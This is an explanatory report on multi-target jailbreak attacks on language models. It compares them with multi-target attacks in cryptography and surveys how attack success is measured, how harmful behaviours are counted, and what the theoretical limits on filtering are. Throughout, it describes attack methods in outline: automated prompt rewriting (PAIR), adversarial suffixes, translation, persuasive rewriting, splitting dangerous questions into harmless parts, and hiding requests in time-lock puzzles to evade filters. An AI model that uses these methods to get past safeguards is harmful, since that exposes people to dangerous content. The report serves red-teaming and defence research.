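# Multi-target jailbreak attacks and the number of harmful behaviours a model must refuse

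## What is a multi-target jailbreak attack?

A multi-target jailbreak attack is an attempt to make a language model give any one of several kinds of help that its developer wants it to refuse. Each kind of help is called a harmful behaviour. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are meant to refuse many of these, including help with nerve agents, malware and harassment. Each behaviour the attacker would accept is a target, and T is the number of targets. The main question is how the effort an attack requires changes as T grows, and so whether a long list of refusals is harder to defend than a short one.

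### How a chat model comes to refuse

After its first round of training, a language model continues text and has no particular tendency to refuse a request for a bomb recipe. Developers then train it to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this. The developers attach the written safety policy to a prompt, have a reasoning model consult the policy and answer, and use a second model to help discard unsafe answers. They then train the chat model to give the remaining answers to the same prompt without the policy. Next, they use reinforcement learning, which gives better answers a higher reward. In the older form of this training, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused.

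That all-or-nothing rule proved brittle. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained this way, gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused the same information when the wording sounded more suspicious. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to what Yuan and colleagues call safe-completions. The reward is now the product r = h × s, where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety, each between 0 and 1, so an answer that plainly breaks the policy gets zero reward however useful it is. The model may answer in full, keep to harmless generalities, or decline and suggest something else. This makes successful attacks harder to count, because a reply can now fall between refusal and compliance.

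Many developers also put classifiers around the model, which are separate programs that flag harmful text. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier scores the reply as the model produces it and can cut it off partway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds, built at Anthropic by training language models on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and restricted content. In automated tests with jailbreaks held back from training, the guarded system refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), replaces the input classifier with one that judges the request and reply together, since a reply in an agreed code can look harmless by itself.

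These classifiers dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Other behaviours on the list had to rely on other defences, so protection varies between behaviours. OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, combines trained refusals with system-level classifiers and offline detection of abuse, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The list also differs between users. The model can refuse a broader range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Here, "refusal mechanism" means whatever makes the system decline, inside the model or around it.

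### What a jailbreak is, and what the attacker can see

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets past a model's refusal mechanism. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, describes a hostile user who designs prompts to draw objectionable content out of a model. The prompt may be a rewording, a piece of role-play, a translation, or a string of near-nonsense found by a search program. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, assume an attacker who can try one jailbreak after another until something works, limited only by the length of the input and the parts of the system closed to users, such as filters and the developer's hidden instructions. A multi-target attacker can also choose which harmful behaviour to elicit.

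How an attacker searches for a jailbreak depends on what they can see. Most people can only type a prompt and read the reply, but that can be enough to mount effective attacks. Robey reports on an automated attack called PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting prompts to use against another. PAIR found a successful jailbreak in 34 seconds on average, at a cost of about three cents, though the models it attacked are now old.

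Some interfaces also return token probabilities. A model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. An attacker can use these probabilities to judge how close a failed prompt came to working. For example, a change to the prompt may raise the chance that the reply opens with "Sure" from one in a million to one in a thousand, even if the model gives the same refusal both times.

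An attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can also calculate which changes to a prompt would make agreement more likely, or retrain the model until it stops refusing. The attacker also avoids any classifier that the developer runs on its own servers. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used the weights of an open model, Vicuna, to search for a suffix that would make it comply with whatever request came before. They obtained 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna. They then tried suffixes built on open models against commercial models that they could reach only by prompting, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude. All of these models are long out of date, but the division between levels of access is still not strict, because someone with text-only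 access to one model can prepare the attack using another model's weights.

### Three things an attacker may want

Two attackers with the same skill and access can have different goals, and that difference matters more here than their choice of technique. The names below are not standard, but the distinctions appear throughout the literature.

In a **named-target attack**, the attacker chooses one specific behaviour in advance. In the formal definition in *SoK* (2026), a systematisation of multi-turn jailbreaks, the attacker starts with one objective and succeeds if a judge's score reaches a set threshold before the turns run out. Getting the model to write working malware would not help an attacker who wants to make a particular weapon, or one with a grudge who wants a letter of false accusations to send to a victim's employer, which is a request in a common test set.

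In a **multi-target attack**, the attacker succeeds by getting the model to produce any one of the T behaviours. For example, a researcher or journalist who wants a publishable failure may not care whether it concerns drugs or forgery. Much red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) has the same aim. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that red-teaming often serves as an "existence proof", which shows that some bad output is possible without trying to measure how often it occurs. The attacker could also be malicious, such as a person who wants to do damage and has not settled on the means.

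In a **universal attack**, a single method must obtain all or nearly all of the harmful behaviours. Someone who wants to sell or share a general-purpose bypass needs a universal attack because its users will make different requests. Sharma and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which a non-expert trying to make a weapon needs help with many separate steps and cannot check the answers. A trick that works on one question in ten is of little use to that person. People disagree about whether this makes universal attacks the right standard for judging a defence.

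OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of its biological and chemical questions, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several prompts. OpenAI could also give smaller awards at its discretion for partial wins, and success on just one question would be at best a partial win. The second task is easier than the first because the attacker can use a different prompt for each question. It falls somewhere between a universal attack and a series of ten named-target attacks.

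The number of questions and the reward have since changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* required one prompt that got the model to answer all five questions, and OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. The rewards presumably reflect the difficulty of the task as well as the danger.

### One result, several scores

Suppose a prompt template elicits 2 of 10 harmful behaviours. There are at least four ways to decide whether the attack succeeded. Let x_i be 1 if the attack elicits behaviour i and 0 if it does not.

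- The mean score is (x_1 + … + x_T)/T, here 20%.
- The any-one score is the largest of the x_i, here 1, so the template succeeds as a multi-target attack.
- The all-targets score is the smallest of the x_i, here 0, so it fails as a universal attack.
- The score for a named target j is just x_j, and it depends on whether j happens to be one of the two.

The mean is also the probability that the template would work for an attacker who wants one behaviour chosen at random from the list. The attack succeeds on the any-one score if the mean is above zero, and on the all-targets score only if the mean is 100%. A mean between zero and 100% doesn't show whether the attack obtained a particular behaviour.

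Published figures usually give the mean. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "attack success rate" sounds like a share of attacks but is normally a share of goals. The other scores can often be calculated from the same data. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. The table shows the invented template beside some of their results, which use a language model's grades of how specific and convincing each reply was. The last two columns are calculated here from their counts.

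| Attack and model | Requests obtained | Mean | Any one | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented template | 2 of 10 | 20% | succeeds | fails |
| Translation into less common languages, Llama 2 | 1 of 50 | 2% | succeeds | fails |
| Translation into less common languages, Qwen3 | 0 of 50 | 0% | fails | fails |
| Science-fiction template, Vicuna | 16 of 50 | 32% | succeeds | fails |
| Persuasive rewriting, Vicuna | 50 of 50 | 100% | succeeds | succeeds |

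The translation attack ranked last of the eight by average across the three models, but it would have met a multi-target attacker's goal on Llama 2. The perfect result in the bottom row came from rewriting that produced a different prompt for each request and chose among five persuasion techniques, so it counts as universal only if the whole procedure counts as one method.

The same thing happens with much stronger defences. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to make a guarded model answer ten questions about weapons. No report answered all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model, and nobody got more than six answers of comparable detail. The defence therefore held against universal attacks, but participants did extract some harmful information, and an attacker satisfied with any one answer would have succeeded.

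A definition that requires answers to "nearly all" questions still needs a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five. By that measure, the older classifiers had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, but only four of those attacks got answers to all eight questions.

Each x_i also depends on the number of attempts. If every attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with p at 1%, 90 attempts bring that chance to about 60%. When they sent Llama 2 each plain request once, with no jailbreak, their language-model grader marked no responses as successful. When they sampled 100 responses to each request, it marked at least one success for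 half of the requests.

Chouldechova and colleagues attribute the gap between two attacks' published success rates, 89% and 31%, to the number of responses each could choose from, which was 392 per request for the first attack and one for the second. The usual success rate counts a behaviour as elicited if any attempt at it succeeds, then averages over behaviours. The multi-target score counts the whole attack as a success if any attempt at any behaviour succeeds.

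This makes the multi-target score unusually sensitive to the judge, the person or model that decides whether an output is harmful. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the translation attack scored 96.0% with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% with the language-model grader. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final replies had merely translated the request back into English. A few such mistakes may change an average only slightly, but one is enough to produce a success on the any-one score. For example, if a hypothetical judge wrongly marked 2% of harmless replies as harmful, independently, and saw one harmless reply for each of 50 behaviours, the chance of at least one false success would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A claim that an attack succeeded on at least one behaviour from a long list is therefore weak evidence until somebody has read the output.

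### A word from cryptography

In this report, the targets of a multi-target attack are behaviours, and the model stays the same. The term comes from cryptography, where it describes an attacker who tries to break any one of many keys or scrambled passwords. Jailbreak papers often use "target" for the model under attack, so "multi-target" could also suggest an attack on several models at once. Zou and colleagues call that "multi-model", which is clearer.

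In the password case, a longer list helps the attacker because one guess, once scrambled, can be checked against every entry. A longer list of forbidden behaviours doesn't help in the same way, because a request to a language model usually asks for one thing. A prompt about malware tests the refusal of malware, and the reply reveals little about nerve agents. If each request has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends ninety requests will succeed at least once about 60% of the time, whether they all ask for the same behaviour or each asks for a different one. The number of forbidden behaviours, T, doesn't affect this result. But the calculation assumes that refusals are equally strong and independent of one another, which is unlikely.

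## What counts as one harmful behaviour?

T, the number of targets, depends on what counts as one target. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tests refusal across 44 categories of unsafe request, such as fraud and self-harm. Each category contains ten requests, and each request also appears in 20 other versions, including slang, other languages and simple codes. So T could be 44, 440 or 9,240 for the same model with the same defences. If every harmful text that a model could write counts separately, T is too large to be useful, because even a 20-sentence answer with two possible wordings for each sentence has over a million versions.

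### Lists of forbidden categories

The longest of the well-known lists, AIR 2024, has 314 categories. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) takes them from eight government policies, from the EU, the US and China, and 16 company policies from nine AI developers. The compilers went through every line by hand and recorded each distinct risk. They avoided using language models, which might have invented entries. They then grouped the 314 risks into 45 broader categories, those into 16, and those into four.

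Small differences between policies can add to the total. OpenAI and Google both restricted unqualified legal, medical and financial advice, but Google's policy for its Gemma models also mentioned accounting and government services, so the compilers added two categories to the list. The categories are also unevenly spread. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), which describes a safety test based on the list, puts 145 of them under one of the four broadest headings.

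No single model has to refuse all 314 categories. Some concern how people deploy a model, such as letting it operate machinery unsupervised, which refusing to answer a question wouldn't prevent. Others come from Chinese restrictions on content such as "undermining national unity", which the compilers regard as censorship. Developers also rewrite their policies. OpenAI's 2024 policy listed risks in less detail than its 2023 policy, so a count based on the policy would have fallen even if the model refused the same requests.

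Xie and colleagues started from ten earlier test sets instead of policies. They merged the existing categories, split up vague ones such as "illegal activities", and used GPT-4 to sort the old requests into the new categories. Four of the researchers reviewed the requests that didn't fit and revised the list until they agreed it needed no more changes. An earlier version had 45 categories, according to *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), a study of why models refuse. The old test sets contained about three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm, so Xie and colleagues wrote new requests so that every category had ten.

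AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, has only 12 categories. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes an open development process with participants from several fields. The benchmark had over 24,000 test prompts at launch (insideHPC, *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark*, 2024). MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* gives 59,624 prompts for a larger family of tests that includes French and Chinese versions and jailbreaks. MLCommons also uses a public set of 1,200 prompts. All of these cover 12 categories, so the number of prompts mainly reflects how thoroughly the testers wanted to test each category.

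Other lists fall between these sizes, but they don't always count the same kind of thing. *Cannot or Should Not?* gives 66 categories for the test set SALAD-Bench and 14 for another, XSafety. Six of XSafety's 14 are attack methods, such as role-play instructions, and an attacker could use any of them to seek many kinds of harm.

For a multi-target attack, it makes sense to count each result the attacker would accept as a separate success. Instructions for two different weapons are two targets, but rewording a question about one weapon doesn't add a target. Policy categories are usually too broad for this count, because a model may refuse one request about fraud and answer another. Specific requests are a better unit, but if a single trick works on ten similar requests, the other nine add little to the attacker's chances.

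### One request in many forms

In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) treat two inputs as the same request if they have the same core meaning and are either both harmful or both harmless. To establish that the meaning is the same, a tester can compare numerical representations of the two texts or specify a change that reasonably preserves meaning, such as translating the text or splitting it over several messages. There is no agreed cut-off for similarity, so the tester still has to judge whether the meanings are close enough.

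They call a system safe across a pair of forms if a safe response to one guarantees a safe response to the other. They tested this with 4,136 harmful instructions, each in six forms. The forms asked for the answer in one of three languages or codes and gave the instruction in either one message or several. This made 24,816 test items. The models' safety varied with the form. However, T was at most 4,136, and probably much lower, because a language model had produced the instructions by adding suggested openings to requests from an older test set.

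Extra forms of a request still help the attacker, because each one is another thing to try. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to work, as in the earlier example, trying six forms of one request is as likely to succeed as trying six different requests. Extra forms help both named-target and multi-target attackers, but extra behaviours help only multi-target attackers, because a named-target attacker wants one particular behaviour and has no use for the others.

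A defender can try to undo this by converting every form of a request back into one. Broomfield and colleagues had a language model rewrite each input as a plain English instruction before the main model judged it, and report that this improved refusal of harmful requests without causing over-refusal. They recommend that the rewriting model be at least as capable as the main one, because otherwise the main model might decode a request that the rewriter can't.

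### Counting the possible answers

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) presents a mathematical model of jailbreaking that splits a prompt into a concept and a query. The **concept** is the subject matter, such as a tutorial on making a cake. The **query** is the wording around it, such as "Tell me how to" or a role-play story. An **explanation** is a possible answer, usually a long piece of text. The attacker may change the query but not the concept, so a harmful concept is close to what this report calls a harmful behaviour.

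For each harmful concept there is a set of harmful explanations, E_h, and a set of safe ones, E_s, which includes refusals. Su and colleagues make three main assumptions:

- The concept alone determines which explanations are possible. Changing the query can only make some of them more or less likely.
- Safety training doesn't remove the harmful explanations. The model can still produce them, perhaps with very low probability, and it produces few irrelevant answers.
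- By changing the query, the attacker can shift the model's probabilities towards harmful explanations by up to a distance ε.

An attack succeeds if it raises the total probability of harmful explanations to a threshold p. The threshold can be small, because an attacker who keeps asking will need about 1/p attempts to get a harmful answer. If n is the total number of possible explanations, the theorem states that a successful query exists with probability at least

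1 − γ_s × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))), where a is approximately (|E_h| − 1 − (n − 1)p) / √((n − 1)p(1 − p)).

Here |E_h| is the number of harmful explanations, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. γ_s measures how strongly training concentrates models in the region that is safe from this attacker. It is the highest density of trained models there, relative to a uniform spread over all possible sets of probabilities. The bound rises as the attacker gets stronger and as the ratio of harmful to safe explanations increases.

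For example, suppose a concept has 1,001 possible explanations, p is 1%, γ_s is 1, and the attacker can't shift the probabilities. The formula then gives a lower bound of about 50% with 11 harmful explanations and over 99% with 20. A model that spread its probability at random would, on average, give 20 of the 1,001 explanations about 2% of it, which is above the 1% threshold.

But safety training is supposed to prevent that random spread. If it makes the densest part of the safe region 1,000 times denser than a uniform spread would, γ_s is 1,000. The bound for 20 harmful explanations then falls below zero, so it guarantees nothing. Su and colleagues title the theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but they say it applies only if training hasn't concentrated the model in an extremely safe area. The theorem doesn't establish whether a real model meets that condition.

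The assumption that harmful explanations survive training is more plausible. Su and colleagues cite earlier work that obtained harmful answers to plain requests just by changing how the model samples its words. Nguyen and colleagues' repeated sampling of Llama 2 also supports the assumption. Both results come from older open models.

The theorem depends heavily on the third assumption, which gives the attacker the power to push the model towards harm without showing where that power comes from or how many queries it takes to find the right wording. The probability in the theorem is the chance that a model drawn from the possible results of safety training can be broken on this concept. This is easy to confuse with the chance that one attempt on a particular model succeeds.

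Counting explanations is also a problem because a developer could increase n, and so lower the bound, by adding thousands of paraphrases of "Sorry, I can't help" to the model's possible answers. The model might still be just as easy to break. Su and colleagues argue that no hand-made set of safe answers could match the number of harmful ones, but a language model can paraphrase a refusal as easily as anything else.

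Su and colleagues tested their ideas in practice by changing the safety training. Such training usually penalises a model for differing too much from its earlier version, which may answer harmful requests. For those requests, they compared the new model with the earlier model's response to a version of the prompt that included a request for safe behaviour. On one benchmark, the average attack success rate across behaviours and methods fell from 42% to 37%, but a method that encourages safer answers would probably help whether or not the theorem described real models well.

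The theorem deals with one harmful concept at a time, so T doesn't appear in it. For several concepts, the chance that a model can be broken on at least one is no lower than the highest of the bounds for the individual concepts. This follows from basic probability, whether or not the refusals are independent.

### Harm made from permissible answers

In the attacks described so far, each success was a harmful answer that a judge could identify, but some attackers don't need such an answer. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants to defraud elderly people. A model may refuse to explain how, but answer separate questions about common scams and how to gain a person's trust. Those questions also have honest uses, and none of the answers has to break the rules.

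Glukhov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of adversary. A **security adversary** tries to make the model produce an output from a forbidden set. The score is 1 if the output is in the set and 0 otherwise, so successes can be counted. An **inferential adversary** tries to learn something forbidden, and may combine permissible outputs to do so. The score is the amount learned across the whole exchange, with no natural threshold between failure and success.

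To measure this, they used multiple-choice questions and compared the probability the attacker assigned to the correct answer before (b) and after (c) the exchange. The leakage is c × log(c/b). A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but after the second the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer. Multiplying by c makes the first leak 100 times larger than the second.

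The questions came from WMDP, a set on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Glukhov and colleagues kept the 744 that safety classifiers flagged as unsafe. Small attacking models broke each question into harmless-looking parts, put these to larger models of around 70 billion parameters, and combined the answers. Classifiers screened the exchanges. On average, this method extracted more information than a version of PAIR, the automated jailbreak described earlier, and triggered the classifiers less often. It also remained effective against a model that had undergone "unlearning", training intended to remove hazardous knowledge.

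This is good evidence that a model can help with a question without answering it directly, but weaker evidence of danger. WMDP's experts didn't consider its questions explicitly dangerous, and picking the right answer to a multiple-choice question is much easier than carrying out a plan. The measurement also uses the attacking model's own earlier knowledge as the baseline, so it doesn't show how much more the attacker learned than a textbook could have taught them.

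The approach also changes what T might mean. T could still count the attacker's goals, but a count of forbidden outputs would miss an attack that never produces one. One permissible answer may help with several goals, as advice on gaining trust would help with many kinds of fraud. In that case, a longer list of goals the attacker would accept could make their questions more productive, although the experiment didn't test this. Glukhov and colleagues show that defences that limit the leakage must also make the model less useful to people with innocent questions.

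### When filtering fails for even one target

Counting targets matters less if a filter can't recognise any of them. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that this can happen with filters that sit outside a language model and can't inspect its weights while it is in use. Their main theorem says that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a way of writing harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

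The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. In the standard version, solving the puzzle means squaring a number repeatedly, and using more computers doesn't speed this up. The puzzle's maker has a shortcut because they know two secret prime numbers. Ball and colleagues lock a harmful request with such a puzzle. The locked request looks like random data, and they use it in place of the random choices a program makes when writing an ordinary prompt, so the result reads like any other innocent prompt. The model can recover the hidden data and has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't have enough time to solve it.

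They prove four related results, some of which apply to stronger filters. In the table, "polynomial time" roughly means any running time that stays practical as the problem grows, and a one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

| What the filter does | Filters that fail | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Checks prompts | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
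| Checks prompts, but attacker and model share a secret key | All that run in polynomial time | One-way functions exist |
| Checks prompts, but the model has a public key for coded messages | All that run in polynomial time | Public-key encryption exists |
| Checks prompts and answers together | All efficient filters, even some slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Rewrites prompts | Efficient filters limited to certain edits | A hidden watermark can survive those edits |

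The cryptographic assumptions are widely accepted, but the models in the proofs are artificial. Ball and colleagues construct a model that looks for hidden puzzles and follows whatever it finds inside. In the result about answers, they also define harm so that an answer counts as harmful because of a message locked inside it. The theorems show that no general method of outside filtering can work for every possible model, but not that filters fail on the models people use now. Ball and colleagues accept that their examples are contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have led to real attacks, including the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016.

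These results do not depend on T because the same construction can hide any harmful request. Even if the list of forbidden behaviours had only one entry, the attacker could lock that request in a puzzle and the filter would still be unable to detect it, because a shorter list does not make the puzzle easier to solve.

The results leave room for another defence, which is to train the model itself to refuse. Once the model has unlocked the request, it responds as it would have if the request had arrived openly, and the proof assumes that this response is harmful. If the model reliably refused that one behaviour, hiding the request from the filter would gain the attacker nothing. These theorems don't address whether such training is easier for a short list of behaviours than for a long one.

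## How much cheaper is it in theory to hit any one of many targets?

In cryptography, an attacker who will accept any one of T targets may need only 1/T of the work needed to hit one specific target, but this saving depends on a condition that most jailbreak attempts don't meet.

### The saving for hashes and keys

A hash function turns an input of any length, such as a password, into a short string of fixed length. Computing the output is easy, but it is hard to find a **preimage**, which is an input that produces a given output. If an n-bit hash function has no weaknesses, an attacker can only find a preimage by guessing inputs and hashing each one until the output matches. Each guess matches with probability p = 1/2^n, so the expected number of guesses is 1/p, or 2^n.

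Now suppose the attacker has T different outputs, and a preimage of any one of them will do. Each guess still takes one hash computation, but the attacker can compare the result with all T outputs. The chance of a match rises to Tp, and the expected number of guesses falls to 1/(Tp). Cryptographers measure security in bits, where b bits means that an attack takes about 2^b steps. The loss of security is therefore

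log2(1/p) − log2(1/(Tp)) = log2 T bits.

The same reasoning applies to secret keys. AES-128 is a widely used cipher with a 128-bit key. If 2^20 people (about a million) encrypt the same known text, each with their own key, an attacker can encrypt that text with a guessed key and compare the result with all the ciphertexts. The expected number of guesses falls from 2^128 to 2^108, or from 128 bits of security to 108. That many guesses is still impractical. Bernstein (2015), in *Break a dozen secret keys, get a million more for free*, estimated that a serious attacker could perform more than 2^80 useful operations in a year. At 2^80 a year, 2^108 operations would take over 200 million years.

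These figures assume random guesses that may repeat. An attacker who never repeats a guess would find a single key after about 2^127 guesses on average, and the first of the million keys after about 2^108, so the saving is about 19 bits, not 20.

With shorter keys, the loss can make an attack practical. Bernstein cites an attack by Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar on a system that authenticates messages with tags produced using 80-bit keys. The attacker gets 2^20 users to each produce a tag for the same message, and can then find one user's key after about 2^60 operations. Chatterjee and colleagues considered this feasible.

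Bernstein also compares a million 80-bit cipher keys with a million 160-bit elliptic-curve keys, which people use in public-key cryptography. Breaking one key of either kind takes about 2^80 operations.

| Operations | Average number of cipher keys found | Average number of elliptic-curve keys found |
|---|---|---|
| 2^50 | 1/2^10 | 1/2^60 |
| 2^60 | 1 | 1/2^40 |
| 2^70 | 2^10 | 1/2^20 |
| 2^80 | 2^20 (all) | 1 |
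| 2^90 | all | 2^20 (all) |

Having a million targets makes finding the first cipher key take a million times less work, but it doesn't reduce the work of finding the first elliptic-curve key. An attacker can turn one elliptic-curve public key into any number of disguised versions, and breaking any of these reveals the original. An attacker with a single target can therefore create extra targets without other people's keys. More keys do reduce the average work per key, since finding all million takes 2^90 operations, or 2^70 each. But the lower average doesn't help a multi-target attacker, who can stop after the first success.

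### From Merkle's idea to parallel search

*(Chosen-multi-target) preimage attacks on reduced Grøstl-0*, by Emami, Gauravaram and colleagues, credits the cryptographer Ralph Merkle with the idea of attacking one of many hash outputs. It also gives an example in which having T targets reduces the work by less than a factor of T. Part of the hash function Grøstl-0 combines the results of two scrambling functions. An attacker can pair each query to one function with every query to the other, so q queries give roughly q² combinations to compare with the target.

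Having T targets multiplies the chance of success by T. But because this chance grows with the square of the number of queries, q, the number of queries needed falls only by a factor of √T. For a 512-bit output, 2^64 targets reduce it from 2^256 to 2^224, which lowers the exponent by 32 instead of 64.

The simple calculation also ignores the work of comparing a guess with T targets. Storing a very long list takes a lot of hardware, and data takes time to travel across it. *Quantum algorithms to find collisions* (2017), on the cr.yp.to blog, explains how van Oorschot and Wiener's parallel search avoids most of this overhead. Each processor hashes a starting value, hashes the result, and continues until it reaches a "distinguished point", such as an output that begins with 20 zeros. The attacker stores only these endpoints.

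If two chains reach the same value, they follow the same path from then on and finish at the same endpoint. The attacker can run a chain forward from each target, then run others from guesses. When two endpoints match, the attacker retraces the chains to see whether the guess led to a target. A chain that stops at 20 zeros is about a million values long on average, so the attacker makes about one comparison per million guesses. The work also divides easily between processors.

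### Quantum search

Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, would let a large quantum computer search 2^128 keys in about 2^64 steps. As with Grøstl-0, the chance of success grows with the square of the number of steps, so T targets divide the number of steps by √T at best. With 2^20 targets, the search would take about 2^54 steps.

Those steps have to run one after another, however. Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog gives the example of an attacker who needs a result within ten years and whose computer takes a microsecond per step. The attacker has time for only about 2^48 steps, which would search 2^96 keys. Searching all 2^128 would require 2^32 quantum computers, which would perform 2^80 steps in total instead of 2^64. Splitting the search between m machines makes it only √m times faster.

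Using many targets in parallel is harder still, because the machines have to compare guesses with targets during the quantum search, and the time spent moving data can cancel the gain. Banegas and Bernstein found a partial solution that combines Grover's algorithm with chains and distinguished points. According to the cr.yp.to blog, it reduces the hardware needed to meet a given time limit by a factor of nearly √T. With the same hardware, it reduces the time by a factor of nearly T^(1/4). For 2^20 targets, those factors are at most about 1,000 and 32. If moving data took no time or hardware, the hardware needed would fall by a factor of nearly T. These results describe how the required time and hardware grow for very large problems, so they don't give the exact reduction for any real cipher.

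### Why the saving usually disappears for jailbreaks

The T-fold saving requires each trial to test every target. With AES, this works because everyone has encrypted the same text. In a mailing-list reply, *Dan Bernstein has a new blog entry on key breaking*, Huitema questioned how often an attacker could count on that. If everyone had encrypted a different text, testing a guessed key against T targets would take T separate encryptions, and the saving would disappear.

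Most jailbreaks are like this second case. When each query asks for one behaviour and has the same independent chance p of success, the expected number of queries is 1/p, regardless of T. If p is 1 in 10,000, the attacker should expect to send 10,000 queries whether they would accept only one behaviour or any of 100. The cryptographic formula would give about 100 queries for an attacker who would accept any of 100.

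A reply usually deals only with the behaviour requested, so comparing it with the whole list of forbidden behaviours rarely helps, though a judge could easily do so.

This report generalises the calculation by replacing T with r, the number of behaviours that one query tests. If the query has the same small chance p of obtaining each of them, and these chances are independent, the expected number of queries is about 1/(rp). The value of r is T in an attack on hashes and 1 in an ordinary jailbreak. If some behaviours are easier to obtain than others, a longer list can help the attacker even when r is 1, because they can pick an easy one.

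### When one attempt counts for several targets

There are three main ways for r to rise above 1, or for attempts on different behaviours to share their cost.

**The attacker doesn't choose the output in advance.** Some attacks may disrupt a model enough that it produces unpredictable text, which the attacker can check for anything harmful. The chance of success is then the total probability of all the outputs on the list of harmful behaviours. Adding a behaviour to the list helps the attacker only as much as the model is likely to produce it unprompted, so a hundred very unlikely behaviours could add less than one common one.

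**One query contains several requests.** If p is 0.1% and each request succeeds independently, putting ten requests in one query would reduce the expected number of queries from 1,000 to about 100. But a model that detects one harmful request may refuse all ten. If the requests always succeed or fail together, the attacker gains nothing from the other nine. The reduction also depends on whether the attacker counts queries or computation, because ten full answers take about ten times as much computation as one.

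**The attacker reuses work.** In some attacks on ciphers, the attacker does a large computation before seeing any victim's data, then saves part of the results and uses them later to find a key more quickly. Khoo and Tan (2012), in *Breaking the Estream Finalists and AES Modes of Operation*, analysed an attack of this kind on the cipher Grain-128. When the attacker would accept the key of any one of 2^20 users, the preparation fell from 2^120 to 2^110 operations and the later stage from 2^104 to 2^94. Each stage therefore took about 1,000 times fewer operations with about a million times as many targets.

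The equivalent for a jailbreak would be a prompt template that an attacker develops once and then tries on every behaviour. This could greatly reduce the attacker's work, depending on whether a method that breaks one refusal also breaks others.

### What feedback does to the saving

The analysis so far assumes that an attacker learns nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed. Many attackers learn more, and the more they learn, the less extra targets help them.

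Suppose an attacker has a fixed pool of N possible prompts, T of which would produce a harmful answer the attacker would accept. With no feedback, the attacker needs about N/T queries. If each reply gives the attacker b bits of useful information about where the successful prompts are, the attacker needs about log2(N/T)/b queries, because one bit is enough to halve the number of possibilities.

For example, let N be 2^30, T be 2^10 and b be 1. The table compares this with having a single successful prompt.

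| | One successful prompt | 2^10 successful prompts | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | about 1 billion queries | about 1 million queries | about 1,000-fold |
| One bit per query | 30 queries | 20 queries | one third |

Binary search shows why the saving is so much smaller. With 1,024 successful prompts scattered through the pool, the attacker can discard half the pool without a query, because the other half almost certainly contains some of them. Ten such halvings leave about a million prompts, with one successful prompt among them on average. Finding it takes another 20 halvings, which do require queries. An attacker with only one successful prompt to find would need queries for the first ten halvings too.

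This is a heuristic, not a theorem about language models. A query to a real model doesn't reveal which half of a pool contains a successful prompt, and the attacker may not be able to design queries that split the possibilities evenly. Feedback can also mislead. For example, a change to the prompt may make the reply more likely to open with "Sure" without leading to a harmful answer.

The N/T formula is consistent with the earlier result that T makes no difference, because the size of the pool, N, can grow with T. If every behaviour brings its own M possible prompts, one of which works, the pool contains TM prompts and T successes. A blind search then takes about TM/T = M tries, whatever T is. Extra behaviours shorten the search only if they increase the number of successful prompts by a larger proportion than they increase the size of the pool.

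### How much do replies reveal?

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a similar-looking formula. They argue that an attacker needs at least log2(1/ε)/I queries, where I is the number of bits each reply reveals about a hidden property T. For jailbreaks, T is whether the attack succeeds, not the number of targets.

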